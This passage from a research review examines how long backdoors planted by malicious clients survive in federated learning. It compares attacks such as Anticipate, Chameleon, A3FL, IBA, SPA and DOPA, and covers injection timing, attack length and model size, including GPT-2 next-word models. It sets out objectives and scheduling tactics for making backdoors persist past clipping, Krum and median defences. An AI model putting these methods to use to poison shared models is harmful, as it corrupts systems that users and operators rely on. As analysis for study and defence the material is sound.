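where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_c$ is the Hessian of the clean loss. Along a direction in which the clean loss has curvature $h$, the step multiplies the attacker's change by $1 - \eta h$. Where the clean loss is flat, the change survives intact. Anticipate therefore tends to put the backdoor where clean training will leave it alone, which is also Neurotoxin's aim, but it needs no mask.

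Suppose two parameters, A and B, contribute equally to the backdoor's score. Each round of benign training halves any change to A and does not affect B. An attacker who can send an update of length 1 and optimizes only for the current round raises both by 0.71. With $k = 9$, a change to A counts $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{256} \approx 2$ times over the nine models, while a change to B counts nine times. If the loss falls in proportion to the score, the best update raises A by 0.22 and B by 0.98. This update adds 1.19 to the score at first, compared with 1.41 for the equal update. After five benign rounds it still adds 0.98, while the equal update adds only 0.73.

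A real attacker cannot see the other clients' data, and simulating all of those clients would take too much computation. Anticipate therefore simulates only some of them, giving each a new random batch of the attacker's own clean data at every optimisation step. On CIFAR-10, a simulation of ten clients over five rounds fit on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory. Wen and colleagues varied the attacker's data from 100 to 700 images while each benign client had 500. More data made the backdoor more robust, but 100 images were enough for a fairly strong attack. Random noise did not work well enough in place of other clients' images, so the simulation has to resemble real training at least roughly.

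The main experiments ran for 2,000 rounds with ten clients per round, and the attacker took part in randomly chosen rounds among the first 500. The table gives the ASR averaged over five runs and over all rounds after the last malicious update. "Non-IID" means clients hold different mixtures of classes.

| Task | Malicious updates | Baseline | Anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 100 | 47.6% | 73.8% |
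| CIFAR-10, evenly mixed | 100 | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Reddit, next word | 50 | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment140 | 100 | 26.9% | 29.9% |

Anticipate's gain is large on both versions of CIFAR-10 and very small on Sentiment140. On Reddit, where the backdoor completes a sentence about pasta from Astoria with "delicious", Anticipate almost triples the average attack success rate (ASR), but the backdoor still fails more than two-thirds of the time. In the non-IID CIFAR-10 run that Wen and colleagues plot, the ASR was about 60% after 1,500 rounds with only benign clients, compared with 20% for the baseline.

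Anticipate's advantage on non-IID CIFAR-10 shrank to about four points (68.0% against 63.7%) when the attacker took part in consecutive rounds. This makes sense if Anticipate mainly helps by preserving the backdoor between the rounds the attacker joins. But on Sentiment140 the advantage grew to nine points with consecutive rounds, which does not fit that explanation.

Simulating more future rounds made the backdoor take hold faster, but did not always make it last longer. Wen and colleagues compared horizons from 3 to 11 rounds on non-IID CIFAR-10, and the ASR at the end of training was highest at $k = 9$. The two-parameter example suggests why longer horizons speed up insertion. The attacker participates in 100 of 500 rounds, or once every five rounds on average, so changes that survive until it next participates accumulate. The horizon of 9 may have beaten 11 by chance, or the simulation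 may become less accurate the further it runs, because every simulated client uses the attacker's data.

One variant of the attack counts only the loss after the last simulated round. It produced the most durable backdoor of the versions tested but took much longer to insert, so an attacker who can join only a few rounds may have to settle for a less durable backdoor that is faster to insert.

Anticipate also became less effective as more clients took part in each round. With more than 20 clients, the attacker needed more than 100 visits. This seriously limits the attack on phones, where the server typically selects hundreds of clients per round.

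### Separating poisoned images from their neighbours

Dai and Li designed Chameleon around their finding that interferers shorten a backdoor's life and facilitators prolong it. The attack makes the model represent poisoned images less like interferers and more like facilitators. To do this, it treats the network as an encoder and a classifier. The encoder, which is everything except the final classification layers, turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the classifier turns the embedding into a label.

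In the first stage, the attacker trains only the encoder, on a mixture of poisoned and clean images. The training uses supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the embeddings of images with the same label and pushes the others apart. Dai and Li's loss adds up a contribution from every image. For image $i$, it is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j \in S_i} \log \frac{\beta_i\, e^{z_i \cdot z_j / \tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_a / \tau}}$$

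where $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, scaled to length 1, and $S_i$ is the set of $n_i$ images with the same label. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near from distant embeddings. The weight $\beta_i$ equals a chosen number $\beta > 1$ for images with the attacker's target label and 1 for all others.

For example, an attacker might label a green car as a dog and train on it together with one real dog and one ordinary car. With $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, if the green car's embedding has a similarity of 0.9 to the ordinary car's and 0.1 to the dog's, its loss is 1.17. If training reverses the two similarities, the loss falls to 0.37. When benign clients later train on ordinary cars, this should then affect the green car less, and when they train on dogs, they should reinforce the backdoor.

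In the second stage, the attacker freezes the encoder and trains the classifier on the same images with the usual cross-entropy loss. The freeze applies only to the attacker's local training, so benign clients still update both the encoder and the classifier. The global model's architecture is unchanged.

The weight $\beta$ is meant to strengthen the pull between poisoned images and facilitators, but it cannot do so in the formula as printed. The logarithm turns it into a separate term, $\log \beta_i$, which does not depend on the model and so does not affect the gradient. Changing $\beta$ did affect the results, so the experiments presumably applied it outside the logarithm.

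For a pixel pattern that varied in position, the backdoor lasted longer as $\beta$ rose from 3 to 12. For cars with racing stripes, the best value was 4. Dai and Li explain that artificial patterns are easy to tell apart from interferers, so the attacker can concentrate on facilitators. A car with racing stripes still looks like a car, and pulling it too strongly towards birds, the target class, makes it harder to separate from other cars.

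Semantic backdoors, whose triggers occur naturally in the images, benefited most. The attacker took part in 230 consecutive rounds on CIFAR-10 and 150 on CIFAR-100, and the server clipped updates. The comparison covers the baseline attack, Neurotoxin and Anticipate.

| Backdoor | Chameleon's 50%-lifespan | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Car in front of a striped wall (CIFAR-10) | 1,106 | 283 |
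| Car with racing stripes (CIFAR-10) | 264 | 70 |
| Bicycle on a black background (CIFAR-100) | 661 | 229 |

With racing stripes, Anticipate had not reached an ASR of 100% when the attack ended. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 92% with Chameleon's backdoors, so the model was much closer to convergence than in the Neurotoxin experiments. Across all triggers, Chameleon extended backdoor lifespans by factors of 1.2 to 4. The smallest gains must have come from artificial patterns, since the lifespan of every semantic backdoor grew by a factor of at least 2.8. This fits Dai and Li's explanation.

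The bicycle backdoor lasted 661, 261 and 393 rounds as the clients' data became increasingly uneven. Dai and Li expected uneven data to shorten lifespans because it may leave the attacker with few interferers and facilitators to train on. The rise from 261 to 393 shows that either lifespans don't fall steadily as data becomes more uneven or single lifespans are noisy. Under FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises clients for moving far from the global model, the same backdoor lasted 1,522, 422 and 508 rounds. Slower drift would explain why it lasted longer than under FedAvg in all three cases.

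### Tuning the trigger to a moving model

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, let the attacker redesign the trigger as training proceeds. The trigger is a small square in the corner of the image, and the attacker optimises its pixels. An obvious method is to choose the pattern that best produces the target label on the current global model, but the pattern may stop working once the model changes. A3FL therefore also tests the pattern on an adversarial copy of the model, which the attacker trains to classify triggered images correctly:

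$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ L(x \oplus \delta,\, \tilde{y};\, \theta_t) + \lambda\, L(x \oplus \delta,\, \tilde{y};\, \theta'_t) \right]$$

$$\theta'_t = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ L(x \oplus \delta,\, y;\, \theta) \right]$$

Here $x \oplus \delta$ is an image with trigger $\delta$, $y$ is its true label, and $\tilde{y}$ is the attacker's target. The attacker alternates between the two problems, taking several steps to improve the trigger against both models and then one step to train the copy $\theta'_t$ to resist it. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the copy moves away from the real model, because a copy that has fully unlearned the trigger would give the attacker no useful direction for improving it. The client then adds the finished trigger to a quarter of its images and trains as usual.

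The adversarial copy is a worst case. Benign clients don't know the trigger, so their training never opposes it this directly.

In the main durability test on CIFAR-10, five of 100 clients were malicious during rounds 1,900 to 2,000, and the server clipped updates. The attack success rate was still above 80% in round 3,000, after 1,000 rounds with only benign clients. The success rates of four other attacks soon fell below 50%.

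The adversarial copy accounts for only part of this durability. With 20 malicious clients and no clipping, the full attack's success rate was 97.7% after 500 benign-only rounds and 84.7% after 1,000. Without the copy, the trigger was tuned only to the current model, and the rates were 93.4% and 69.0%.

Nguyen and colleagues train IBA's trigger generator in two phases. At first, the malicious client trains its model honestly and submits an unpoisoned update, while the generator learns to fool that model. The client starts poisoning only when the generator reaches an 85% success rate on the local model, a threshold given in the paper's supplement. From then on, the client also trains its model to give the target label to the generated images, and periodically retrains the generator to keep up with the global model.

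A limit on how much the generator may change each pixel starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 0.1% per round towards 0.05, which it would reach after about 1,800 rounds. The attacker left the CIFAR-10 experiment after 400 rounds, when the limit would still have been at least 0.20, a fifth of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. It is much easier to make a working trigger with changes of that size than with changes limited to 0.05.

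Besides the 250-round tests described earlier, a longer run on handwritten digits showed almost no decline over more than 1,000 benign-only rounds. By contrast, 3DFed, an attack that adjusts itself using feedback from the global model, fell from 86.0% to 9.7% on digits within 50 rounds of losing that feedback. IBA's tests against server defences do not measure persistence, because the attacker kept returning every ten rounds. The durability results are also harder to interpret because the attacker can train the generator without taking part in a round, and the supplement does not specify whether the generator stayed fixed after the attacker left.

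### SPA and DOPA

*SPA*, from June 2025, combines a tuned trigger with an idea close to Chameleon's. The attacker trains the model to move the embeddings of triggered images towards those of real images from the target class, rather than to output the target label for triggered images. A second loss keeps the embeddings of clean images close to those of the current global model, which preserves accuracy.

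SPA compares clean and triggered embeddings using the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets onto many random lines, sorts the points along each line and measures the gaps between points of the same rank. For example, if three clean embeddings land at 1, 2 and 4 on a line and three triggered ones land at 3, 5 and 6, the gaps are 2, 3 and 2. The attacker reduces these gaps over all the lines, which aligns the two sets overall without forcing any triggered image to match a particular clean one.

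The attacker also searches for a trigger that already pushes the current global model towards the target class. The paper calls this weakness a "natural backdoor" and predicts that it will survive later updates because it lies close to features the model already uses. An additional loss limits how much the trigger changes the embeddings of target-class images.

SPA's attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90% for 900 benign-only rounds in a test with three malicious clients. The main comparison with other attacks used only one malicious client, which the server selected about ten times, and SPA's ASR was above 98% on all three image datasets. But training stopped in round 2,100, when the attack window closed, so those results include no benign-only rounds.

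Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, published in August, tune the trigger on several simulated client models at once. The attacker copies the global model, trains each copy on a different subset of local data with its own learning rate, and looks for a trigger that works on all of them. Each copy gives a gradient $g_k$ for improving the trigger. The attacker takes a weighted average of these gradients, favouring copies on which the trigger already works well, and measures how far they agree:

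$$C = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \max\left(0,\; \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert \lVert g_j \rVert}\right)$$

$C$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the $K$ gradients, with negative values counted as zero. The attacker multiplies the step size by $1 + \lambda C$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly $C$ affects the step. If three gradients have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, then $C = 0.43$, and with $\lambda = 1$ the step is 43% longer. The idea is that a change that helps on several differently trained models should also help on the models that later rounds produce.

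One client in 100 was malicious, and only during the first 50 rounds, so the server would have selected it about five times. Training started from a clean pretrained model. Most of the reported ASRs are averages over rounds 51 to 60, the first ten benign-only rounds. In a longer test on CIFAR-10, which ran to round 2,000, the ASR stayed near 100% for the 1,950 benign-only rounds under several server defences. Under trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging, the attack remained effective until about round 1,200. Qin and colleagues give no threshold for "effective", so this is not a lifespan in the usual sense.

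### Stored backdoors and adversarial examples

The triggers in A3FL, IBA, SPA and DOPA may partly be adversarial examples, inputs that exploit weaknesses an ordinary model already has. When an A3FL attacker first takes part, the global model contains no backdoor, but the first term of the objective already optimizes the trigger to fool that model. To the extent that a trigger works this way, benign clients have no stored backdoor to erase. They would have to remove the model's general weakness to such patterns, which training on clean images is not designed to do.

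An attacker who relies on adversarial examples needs only a copy of the model and doesn't have to take part in training, so blocking malicious updates or retraining on trusted devices would do little to stop the attack.

IBA provides the clearest sign that adversarial examples contribute to the attack success rate (ASR). Poisoning begins only after IBA's generator can fool an unpoisoned local model on 85% of images, and the global model's ASR was 87.5% when the attacker left the CIFAR-10 experiment. The stored backdoor could therefore have raised the ASR only slightly, although the two rates come from different models and poisoning may have kept the trigger working as the noise limit shrank.

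DOPA's results under median aggregation suggest the same thing. The server takes the median of each parameter across ten clients, so a single malicious client cannot push the median outside the range of the benign values. DOPA still reached an ASR of 99.9% after about five visits. Small shifts in millions of parameters could add up to a backdoor, but it is at least as plausible that the trigger needs little or no backdoor to work.

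Other results show that poisoning did contribute. Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested A3FL against Krum, in which the server keeps only the update closest to the others. They report that the ASR quickly reached 100% once Krum selected a malicious client, which implies that the trigger worked less well before. Qin and colleagues also ran A3FL with one malicious client and found an ASR of 99.2% under FedAvg but only 11.2% under Krum. If the trigger alone had been enough, rejecting the malicious updates should have made little difference.

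However, *SPA* reports 96.0% for A3FL under Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates. The two experiments used different settings, and Multi-Krum may have accepted the malicious updates, so comparing the results does not show how effective A3FL's trigger is on its own. Optimising a trigger also does not guarantee durability, since F3BA and CerP do this but were among the attacks that faded quickly in the A3FL experiments.

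Nguyen and colleagues report ASRs for models without an attack, but these baselines are not the missing control, because the team apparently measured them without a tuned trigger. The ASRs are 9.5% on CIFAR-10, 9.3% on handwritten digits and 0.6% on a 200-class dataset, close to the 10% and 0.5% that chance would give for one target class. A generator that fools an unpoisoned local model 85% of the time should produce far higher rates.

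SPA's ablation is incomplete in a similar way. Leaving out the trigger tuning lowered the attack success rate from 99.9% to 68.1%, but every version kept the loss that implants the backdoor. Testing a tuned trigger on a model with no implanted backdoor would have shown how much the trigger achieves by itself.

To isolate the effect of poisoning, researchers could start two runs from the same saved model, with the same clients and random seeds. The malicious client would attack in one run and train honestly in the other. When the attack ends, the researchers would freeze the trigger and apply it to both models in every later round. If the attack success rate is 85% in the poisoned run and 25% in the clean one, poisoning accounts for the difference of 60 percentage points.

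The clean run could still understate what an attacker can do without poisoning, because the attacker tuned the trigger to the poisoned model. The researchers should tune a second trigger on the clean model, with the same size limit and number of steps, and track its success rate over the same rounds. If that trigger lasts as long as the original, joining the training did not make the attack last longer.

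## Experiments on when and for how long the attacker takes part

An attacker's schedule can affect a backdoor's lifespan as much as the attack method does. When Zhang and colleagues extended the baseline attack on their Reddit model from 40 rounds to 100, the backdoor lasted 5 to 9 times as long, depending on the trigger. Switching the 40-round attack from the baseline to Neurotoxin made the backdoor last 3 to 6 times as long.

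### Early and late injection

Bagdasaryan and colleagues injected the same backdoor into a word-prediction model at different points of a 10,000-round training run. Each time, one malicious client replaced the model in a single round. Backdoors injected in the very early rounds soon disappeared, but those injected after round 1,000, once the model had started to converge, lasted a long time.

Their explanation is that clients teach the model much the same things early in training, such as frequent words, so the combined update is large and overwrites the weights that hold the backdoor. Later updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data, so they largely cancel out when the server averages them.

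For example, suppose that each of 100 clients changes a parameter by a shared amount plus an individual amount that is randomly 0.2 or −0.2. Averaging keeps the shared amount but shrinks the individual amount to about 0.02. If the shared amount is 0.1 early in training and zero later, the parameter moves by about 1 over ten early rounds but typically by only 0.06 over ten late ones.

Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Technical Report*, distinguish two effects of these large early updates on a backdoor. The updates weaken it in the round when it is injected, because model replacement works fully only when the benign updates cancel out, and they overwrite it in later rounds. A backdoor injected early may therefore be short-lived partly because it was weak from the start.

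The team tested the effect of the attack's timing on handwritten digits, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. One client sent a single scaled-up malicious update in round 11, 16 or 21. The model began to converge around round 20. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the ten rounds after injection.

| Class sizes overall | Clients' data | Round 11 | Round 16 | Round 21 |
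|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Moderately uneven | 95.8% | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Equal | Very uneven | 52.9% | 61.3% | 68.4% |
| Unequal | Moderately uneven | 15.5% | 57.7% | 64.4% |
| Unequal | Very uneven | 48.7% | 69.0% | 70.3% |

Timing made almost no difference in the easiest setting, where the backdoor worked nearly perfectly throughout. In the other three, injecting the backdoor later worked better. The size of the effect is uncertain because results varied greatly depending on which client carried out the attack (in one case the standard deviation was 41 percentage points). Ten rounds are also too few to show much about durability, and the average combines how strong the backdoor was at first with how much it faded.

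A second test by the same team comes closer to isolating convergence as the cause. Before the attack, some malicious clients helped the model converge faster by training on data they had rebalanced to resemble the whole population's. With unequal classes and moderately uneven clients, 20% of the clients doing this raised the average ASR from 15.5% to 66.1% for backdoors injected in round 11, but only from 64.4% to 72.4% for those injected in round 21. The larger gain for the earlier backdoors would be expected if slow convergence weakens them, and the injection round stays fixed in each comparison. Few attackers could control 20% of the clients, but with 5% the average for round 11 still rose to 44.8%.

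Alam and colleagues tested PerDoor, their attack on parameters that rarely change, at two injection points. They injected the backdoor either at a "volatile point", when the model's generalisation error still varied widely, or at a "stable point", when the model had nearly finished learning. Backdoors injected at the stable point persisted better. Smaller benign updates may be only part of the reason. The attacker had observed the model 30 times by the stable point, compared with 20 times by the volatile point, so it had more information for choosing which parameters to alter. PerDoor also computes its triggers from the current model, and a nearly finished model probably resembles later versions more closely than a volatile one does.

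In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested early and late injection with FCBA, a distributed attack that divides a trigger into four blocks and gives each of 14 malicious clients a different combination of them. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, attacking before convergence gave a lower ASR than attacking after it, both immediately after the attack and later. On CIFAR-10, attacking early also left the model with low clean accuracy that improved slowly. The team therefore waited for convergence in its main experiments, attacking at round 2 for handwritten digits, round 154 for traffic signs and round 314 for CIFAR-10, so FCBA's published persistence depends on favourable timing.

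A backdoor may fade sooner if injecting it lowers clean accuracy. Liu, Hu and Shu also saw accuracy drop suddenly after early injections and then recover. Benign clients have to send larger updates to repair the model, and those updates could also remove part of the backdoor.

Once the model has converged, waiting longer to attack should bring little benefit, which would explain why *SPA* found little difference between attack times within one late window. The FCBA schedule also shows that the round number alone is a poor measure of training progress, since a model of handwritten digits can be closer to convergence in round 2 than a CIFAR-10 model in round 200.

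### Fewer rounds left to survive

A late backdoor can also reach users because little training remains before release. Suppose a model trains for 3,000 rounds and a backdoor lasts 100 rounds whenever the attacker injects it. A backdoor injected in round 2,950 will be in the released model, while an equally durable one from round 1,000 will not. Bagdasaryan, Alam and the two Liu teams avoid this problem in their experiments on early and late injection by tracking each backdoor from its own injection or the end of its attack.

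An attacker who takes part late in training benefits both from having few rounds left and from smaller benign updates. The distinction between these advantages matters most for models that continue to train after release, because only the second advantage remains.

*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports the best results on CIFAR-10 when poisoning began in round 200 of 500. This is compatible with the evidence for late injection, because the attackers kept poisoning the model until it converged. Malicious clients first trained honestly, then used the nearly converged model to design a faint trigger covering the whole image, and then poisoned their data with it. A middle round can be best for this attack even if backdoors never fade, because an attacker who starts too early designs the trigger for a model that is still far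 from converged, and one who starts in round 400 has only 100 rounds left for poisoning, compared with 300 when starting in round 200.

The attackers in this experiment also took part in almost every round. In the standard CIFAR-10 setting, they controlled 30% of the 100 clients, and the server selected ten clients per round. Only about one round in 44 would have had no malicious client, so the final ASR provides almost no evidence of how long the backdoor would last after the attackers left.

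In practice, attackers cannot choose the rounds in which the server selects them. They can train honestly when selected early and start poisoning once the model's accuracy levels off, but this makes sense only if they expect to be selected again. A phone that takes part 0.3 times on average during training, as in the earlier Gboard example, would usually waste its only opportunity by training honestly. An attacker with many phones, or with access to a model that trains throughout its deployment, can reasonably wait.

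### Attack length

Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the attack on their Reddit model while keeping the triggers and server settings the same. Neurotoxin used a mask ratio of 5% throughout. The table gives the 50%-lifespan, in rounds, after attacks of four lengths.

| Triggers and method | 40-round attack | 60-round attack | 80-round attack | 100-round attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities, baseline | 11 | 18 | 44 | 55 |
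| Nationalities, Neurotoxin | 67 | 110 | 197 | 235 |
| Skin colour, baseline | 17 | 25 | 78 | 108 |
| Skin colour, Neurotoxin | 70 | 105 | 123 | 173 |
| Roads, baseline | 18 | 63 | 124 | 159 |
| Roads, Neurotoxin | 54 | 147 | 235 | 173 |

Making the attack 2.5 times as long made the baseline's backdoor last 5 times as long for the nationality triggers and almost 9 times as long for the road triggers. Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 2.5 to 3.5 times as long, roughly in proportion to the length of the attack.

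Neurotoxin's relative advantage shrank as the attack became longer. It fell from 6.1 to 4.3 times the baseline's lifespan for the nationality triggers and from 4.1 to 1.6 times for the skin-colour triggers. For the road triggers, it nearly vanished. After a 40-round attack, the backdoor lasted 54 rounds with Neurotoxin and 18 with the baseline, but after a 100-round attack it lasted 173 and 159. Zhang and colleagues expected Neurotoxin to help less in short attacks. That might hold for attacks of fewer than 40 rounds, but in the table its relative advantage was larger after shorter attacks.

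Chance may explain part of the collapse in Neurotoxin's advantage on the road triggers. Its lifespan dropped from 235 to 173 rounds when the attack grew from 80 to 100 rounds, and there is no obvious reason why more poisoning would weaken the backdoor. If the lifespan had stayed at 235 rounds, it would still have been about 1.5 times as long as the baseline's.

These results are good evidence that a longer attack itself makes the backdoor more durable. Clean accuracy barely changed during any of the attacks, so the model was not noticeably more mature by the end of the longer ones. The baseline reached full success after about 40 rounds, so further rounds could hardly raise its ASR, but they still made the backdoor last longer.

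How long a backdoor lasts may depend more on the number of malicious updates than on the amount of poisoned data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested this with DBA, an older distributed attack in which four clients each insert one part of the trigger. When they spread the same number of poisoned pixels over 14 rounds instead of four, the backdoor lasted longer on all three datasets. They suggest that the model learns the backdoor better when malicious updates arrive in more rounds.

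Spreading the poisoned images over more updates also lowered their share of the attackers' data. On CIFAR-10, the number of poisoned images in each batch of 64 fell from 14 to 4 to keep the total constant. Dai and Li had found that a smaller poisoned share can make a backdoor last longer, so either the additional updates or the lower share could explain the result.

### How firmly the backdoor takes hold

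Vuillod and colleagues tested attacks of different lengths on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The model had 85.9 million parameters and had already learned to classify ordinary photographs. A hundred clients adapted it to EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images showing ten types of land use. In each of 1,500 rounds, the server selected ten clients, clipped their updates and averaged them.

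Five of the clients were malicious. Each added a 5-by-5-pixel red square to the corner of a quarter of its images and gave those images the attacker's target label. The server selected these clients at random like any others, so it received an average of one malicious update every two rounds. The attack window always began in round 0, and the team removed the malicious clients from the pool after it ended.

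At the end of attack windows lasting 40, 70 and 100 rounds, the ASR was 93.5%, 99.1% and 99.8%, respectively. The 60%-lifespan was more than three times as long after the 100-round window as after the 40-round window. It is unclear whether the paper's lifespans include the attack window, but if they do, subtracting the 40 and 100 attack rounds makes the ratio larger.

A difference of six percentage points in ASR can hide a much larger difference in the strength of a backdoor. The ASR counts how often the attacker's output wins, regardless of the margin by which it wins. Suppose that the margins on triggered images follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1. Then

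$$\text{ASR} = \Phi(m)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. An ASR of 93.5% corresponds to $m = 1.51$, one of 99.8% to $m = 2.88$, and one of 60% to $m = 0.25$. If benign training lowers the mean margin at a steady rate, the stronger backdoor takes 2.1 times as long to reach 60%.

The measured ratio was above 3, so this simple model explains only part of the difference. The stage of training may explain another part, because the 100-round window ended 60 rounds later than the 40-round one, when benign updates may have been smaller. To separate the two effects, all the windows would have to end in the same round.

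The early rounds of each window also contributed little to the backdoor. When Vuillod and colleagues let the attack continue without a limit, the ASR did not begin to rise until about round 15, even though the attackers took part from the start. The model learned to classify the satellite images before it learned the backdoor. A 40-round window therefore gave the attackers about 25 productive rounds, and a 100-round window gave them about 85, or 3.4 times as many. This is close to the ratio of the backdoors' lifespans, though that may be a coincidence.

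Short attack windows are a poor basis for comparing durability, because an attack that installs its backdoor quickly will appear more durable than one that needs more rounds than the window allows. When Vuillod and colleagues extended the window from 30 to 200 rounds, the ranking of attacks by lifespan changed, and so did the effect of LoRA rank, which sets how many parameters the clients train.

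### Gaps between malicious updates

In most of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, the attacker took part in consecutive rounds. In one test it took part only in every second round, so benign clients could partly erase the backdoor in between. The backdoor's lifespan for the skin-colour triggers fell from 17 rounds to 11 with the baseline attack and from 70 to 51 with Neurotoxin, a smaller proportional drop.

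How much the gaps shortened the backdoor's lifespan depends on how many malicious updates the attacker sent. Zhang and colleagues compare the results with a 40-round attack, but they list the attack number for this test as 80. If the attacker sent 40 updates over 80 rounds, the comparison is fair. If the attacker took part 80 times, the results should instead be compared with those of an attack over 80 consecutive rounds, after which the backdoor lasted 78 rounds with the baseline and 123 with Neurotoxin. The gaps would then have cut the baseline's lifespan by 86% and Neurotoxin's by 59%. Under either reading, the backdoor was less durable when the attack had gaps.

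Kaur and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *STAIN-FL*, their study of surveillance video. Under FedAvg, the ASR took an average of 120 rounds to settle below 25% after sparse attacks and 82 rounds after continuous ones. They suggest that continuous poisoning creates a strong backdoor that fades quickly, while gradual poisoning creates one that is harder to dilute.

Their evidence for this is weak. Nearly all the difference comes from the configuration in which the attacker could change only 5% of the parameters. Across the other four configurations, the averages are 88 and 89 rounds. Under FedProx, the order reversed, with 119 rounds for sparse attacks and 136 for continuous ones.

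The result also depends on the ASR threshold. Under FedAvg, the ASR was at or above 25% in an average of 336 rounds after sparse attacks and 301 after continuous ones. At a threshold of 50%, the averages were 2.6 and 7.6 rounds, so continuous attacks lasted longer, although both kinds of backdoor faded almost immediately. Sparse attacks have an advantage only at low ASRs, where the model's ordinary errors may account for many of the apparent successes.

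Kaur and colleagues do not define the continuous and sparse schedules, so it is unclear whether both included the same number of malicious updates. The attacks began in round 50 of 1,000, and one sparse attack was followed by 919 benign-only rounds, so it apparently lasted about 30 rounds. If the continuous attacks lasted as long, they included more malicious updates, and the two schedules differed in the amount of poisoning as well as its frequency.

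However, sparse attacks were clearly stealthier. Under FedAvg, they reduced clean accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points during the attack, compared with 7.5 for continuous attacks. Ordinary training caused fluctuations of 2 to 3 points, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would probably have missed the sparse attacks.

Two experiments described earlier also compared concentrated and spread-out participation. The table lists their results alongside those of Zhang and Kaur. The measures differ between rows, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

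| Experiment | Measure | Concentrated | Spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, baseline | 50%-lifespan | 17 rounds | 11 rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues, Neurotoxin | 50%-lifespan | 70 rounds | 51 rounds |
| Wen and colleagues, baseline on non-IID CIFAR-10 | Average ASR after the attack | 63.7% | 47.6% |
| Lian and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ASR after 100 benign-only rounds | 32.0% | 53.2% |
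| Kaur and colleagues, FedAvg | Rounds to settle below 25% | 82 | 120 |
| Kaur and colleagues, FedProx | Rounds to settle below 25% | 136 | 119 |

Spreading out the malicious updates may help only when the attacker sends enough of them to establish the backdoor despite the gaps. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, gaps could easily have left the baseline's backdoor incomplete. In the experiment by Lian and colleagues, the attackers sent about 80 updates under both schedules, and the ASR was 87% or higher when they stopped. When the backdoor is established, gaps could favour changes that survive benign training, since each time the attacker takes part, it builds on whatever remains of its previous changes. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

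Vuillod and colleagues varied the number of malicious clients, which determines how often one takes part. Over a 200-round window, two, five and ten malicious clients sent about 40, 100 and 200 updates respectively. More frequent participation established the backdoor sooner but did not make it last longer. The attack success rate took 99, 29 and 18 rounds to reach 95%, while the 60%-lifespans were 369, 330 and 363 rounds.

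That pattern did not hold when clients trained only the small matrices of low-rank adaptation. Backdoors then lasted 577 to 589 rounds with two malicious clients and 767 to more than 1,500 rounds with five. Slow installation does not fully explain the difference. With two malicious clients, one of the low-rank versions reached an ASR of 95% after 88 rounds, sooner than the fully trained model did, but its backdoor still lasted about a quarter less time than with five.

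## Comparisons across model sizes

In published comparisons, the effect of model size on how long backdoors last depends on whether size means total parameters, depth, or the number of parameters that clients train. Backdoors lasted much longer in a larger language model than in a smaller one, but most faded sooner in a deeper image classifier. Backdoors lasted longer when clients trained fewer parameters, but only if the attacker had enough rounds to establish them.

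### Total parameters

In 2019, Sun and colleagues listed the effect of model capacity as an open question and mentioned a conjecture that backdoors use capacity the main task doesn't need. A year later, Wang and colleagues varied only the width of their networks. In a text model with layers 25, 50, 100 or 200 units wide, the backdoor was easy to insert at widths of 100 and 200 but harder at 25 and 50, where the model was also worse at its main task. This comparison doesn't show how long the backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves.

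Zhang and colleagues compared durability in two next-word models trained on Reddit posts, an LSTM and the much larger GPT-2, which has about 120 million parameters. The baseline attack lasted 40 rounds in both models. After it stopped, the attack success rate was much higher in GPT-2 for all three sets of triggers, and they concluded that backdoors are harder to erase from large models. Neurotoxin's mask did little to increase durability in GPT-2.

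The two models differed in much more than size. GPT-2 is a transformer, which processes all the words of a passage together, while an LSTM processes them one at a time. GPT-2 had also almost certainly been trained on other text beforehand, since it already predicted 28.7% of next words correctly in round 0, which an untrained model could not do. The attack on GPT-2 began in round 0 and the attack on the LSTM in round 2,000.

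The different starting rounds probably do not explain GPT-2's more durable backdoor. GPT-2 was still adapting to the Reddit data, and its accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points during the attack, while the LSTM's fell slightly. Backdoors injected while a model is still learning usually fade sooner, so the early start should have made GPT-2's backdoor less durable. Pretraining is harder to rule out, because a pretrained model may need only small changes to fit new data, and small changes do less damage to a backdoor.

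Choe and colleagues tested SDBA, their attack on selected layers, on an LSTM with 10 million parameters and a GPT-2 with 124 million. They removed the difference in starting rounds by training both models on benign data until convergence before any attack began. The table shows 50%-lifespans under two server defences, after 100 attack rounds on the LSTM and 30 on GPT-2.

| Defence and attack | LSTM | GPT-2 |
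|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping, Neurotoxin | 61 | 423 |
| Norm clipping, SDBA | 107 | 561 |
| Weak noise, Neurotoxin | 25 | 188 |
| Weak noise, SDBA | 25 | 380 |

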